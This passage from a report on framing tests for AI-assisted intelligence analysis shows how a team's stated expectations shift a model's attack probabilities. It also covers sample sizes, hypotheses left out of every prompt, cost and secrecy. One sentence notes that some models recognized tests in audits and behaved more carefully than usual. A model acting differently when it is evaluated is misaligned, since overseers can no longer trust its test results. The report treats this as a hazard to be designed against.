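| E5. Bridging units moved | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| **Odds of attack** | **1.26** | **0.50** | **0.24** | **5.25** |
| **Probability of attack** | **56%** | **33%** | **19%** | |

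With equal starting odds, the same five reports make an attack "likely" under one prompt and "very unlikely" under another. The test also shows that the framing had the most effect on the model's marks for the leave rosters and the bridging units, and none on its mark for the supplies. An analyst with an hour to spare should spend it on those two items, perhaps by asking a specialist in that army to rate them without seeing the model's marks.

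The number of runs determines how small a shift the test can detect. If the probabilities from a single version vary with a standard deviation of s points, and each version has n runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of:

s × √(2 ÷ n)

With a standard deviation of 12 points and ten runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between two averages is 5.4 points. A difference of less than about twice that, or 11 points, could easily be chance. The 37-point difference in the table is far larger. With three runs the threshold rises to about 20 points, and reducing it to about 5 takes 40 runs. Testing more hypotheses also makes chance differences more common. Six hypotheses and a neutral version give 21 pairs to compare, and the largest of 21 differences will often look large even if the framing had no effect.

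An analyst could report the result within the existing rules. ICD 203 requires analysts to state a judgment's likelihood and their confidence in it in separate sentences. The analyst could call an attack unlikely, then explain in the next sentence that confidence is low because the estimate ranged from 19 to 56 percent depending on what the team said it expected.

### Published uses of such tests

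Researchers have used the same basic design outside intelligence analysis. The hospital-data experiment in *Intelligence Without Integrity* is the closest example, and *FramingQA* and the studies of anchoring are similar.

No intelligence agency appears to have published a framing test, and no researcher appears to have published one on an ACH matrix. Agencies may have run such tests in secret. They have reason to, because ICD 505 requires them to test their AI systems for unexpected changes in performance. The June memorandum also calls for robust systems, which it defines as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances." A model whose ratings depend on the director's mood would not meet that definition on any reasonable reading.

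The Senate bill would require the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, to study how leading models could show bias or cause errors in intelligence used for lethal targeting. The council would have to identify where each error arose and propose ways to catch it. A framing test would suit that task, but the study would not cover ordinary political or military assessments.

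### When every version shares an omission

A stable result can still be wrong, for the same reason that ten runs of one prompt can repeat the same bias. The versions of a framing test differ only in the team's stated expectation. If they all leave something out, comparing them won't reveal it.

Suppose that a better model gave an attack a one-third chance under all three prompts in the brigades case. The test would find no effect of framing. Now add the missing hypothesis that the government is only trying to frighten its neighbor. Assume that a show of force predicts each of the five items as well as an attack or an exercise does, whichever predicts it better. Relative to an exercise, the evidence then has these weights:

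- Attack: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 0.5
- Exercise: 1
- Show of force: 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4

If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability of an attack is 0.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 9 percent, and the probability of a show of force is about 73 percent. The stable one-third estimate of an attack was more than three times too high. Even if a show of force starts out only a quarter as likely as each of the others, it and an exercise both end up at 40 percent, and an attack falls to 20 percent.

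The analyst can look for such omissions with a second test, giving the model the evidence without any hypotheses and asking it to propose its own, again with several versions of the prompt. Any plausible explanation that appears in these lists but not in the director's matrix deserves discussion, even if it isn't added to the matrix. The analyst would be more likely to find one by running the test on more than one model and also asking a person who hasn't seen the director's list.

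A framing test doesn't help when the file is incomplete. If the agency never collected a report on the negotiations between the two governments, the models and the analysts may both fail to think of intimidation. The same applies if a search tool left the report out before the test began. The agency can check for missed reports by repeating the search with neutral wording, but it can only fix a gap in collection by collecting more.

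### Time, secrecy and false reassurance

A full framing test of an ACH matrix with six hypotheses and 40 items of evidence would produce 16,800 ratings if it used seven versions of the prompt with ten runs each. At two minutes a rating, this would take a person 560 hours. A model can produce the ratings quickly, and the analyst only has to read the summary and the few cells whose ratings changed most. Someone still has to write fair versions of the prompt, which is difficult on a short deadline.

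To save time, agencies could test their standard prompts on past cases, repeat the test whenever the model changes, and reserve full tests for close or important questions. Results from past cases may not carry over to new cases, though, because the effect of framing depends on how much room the evidence leaves for interpretation.

Prompt records also take time to read. ODNI's directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* tells analysts to avoid exhaustive lists, so a log of several hundred prompts would have to be kept outside the product, in an archive that reviewers may rarely open. A short notice that AI contributed to the product avoids this problem, but if nearly every product carries the same notice, it won't help readers decide which products to question.

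Secrecy limits who can read the archive. A prompt may identify a source, reveal what an agency doesn't know or record a suspicion about an ally, so an archive of thousands of prompts would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. Under ICD 505, if a model could reveal classified data it has seen, its output normally takes the highest classification of that data. Some readers of a finished assessment would therefore not be allowed to read the record behind it. The result of a framing test is easier to share, because a sentence on how far the estimate moved usually doesn't reveal what the prompts contained.

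The most serious risk may be that a framing test gives false reassurance. A director who wants a clean result could write mild versions of the prompt, so someone else should write the prompts. A model may also recognize the test, as some have in Anthropic's audits, and behave more carefully than usual. Using prompts like those analysts send every day makes the test more realistic. A test that varies only the team's expectation doesn't measure the effect of an old score in the template or a loaded description of the evidence.

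Readers could easily take "the result did not depend on the prompt" to mean that the result is right. To prevent this, the analyst should state what all versions of the prompt shared, including the question, the list of hypotheses and the evidence file.
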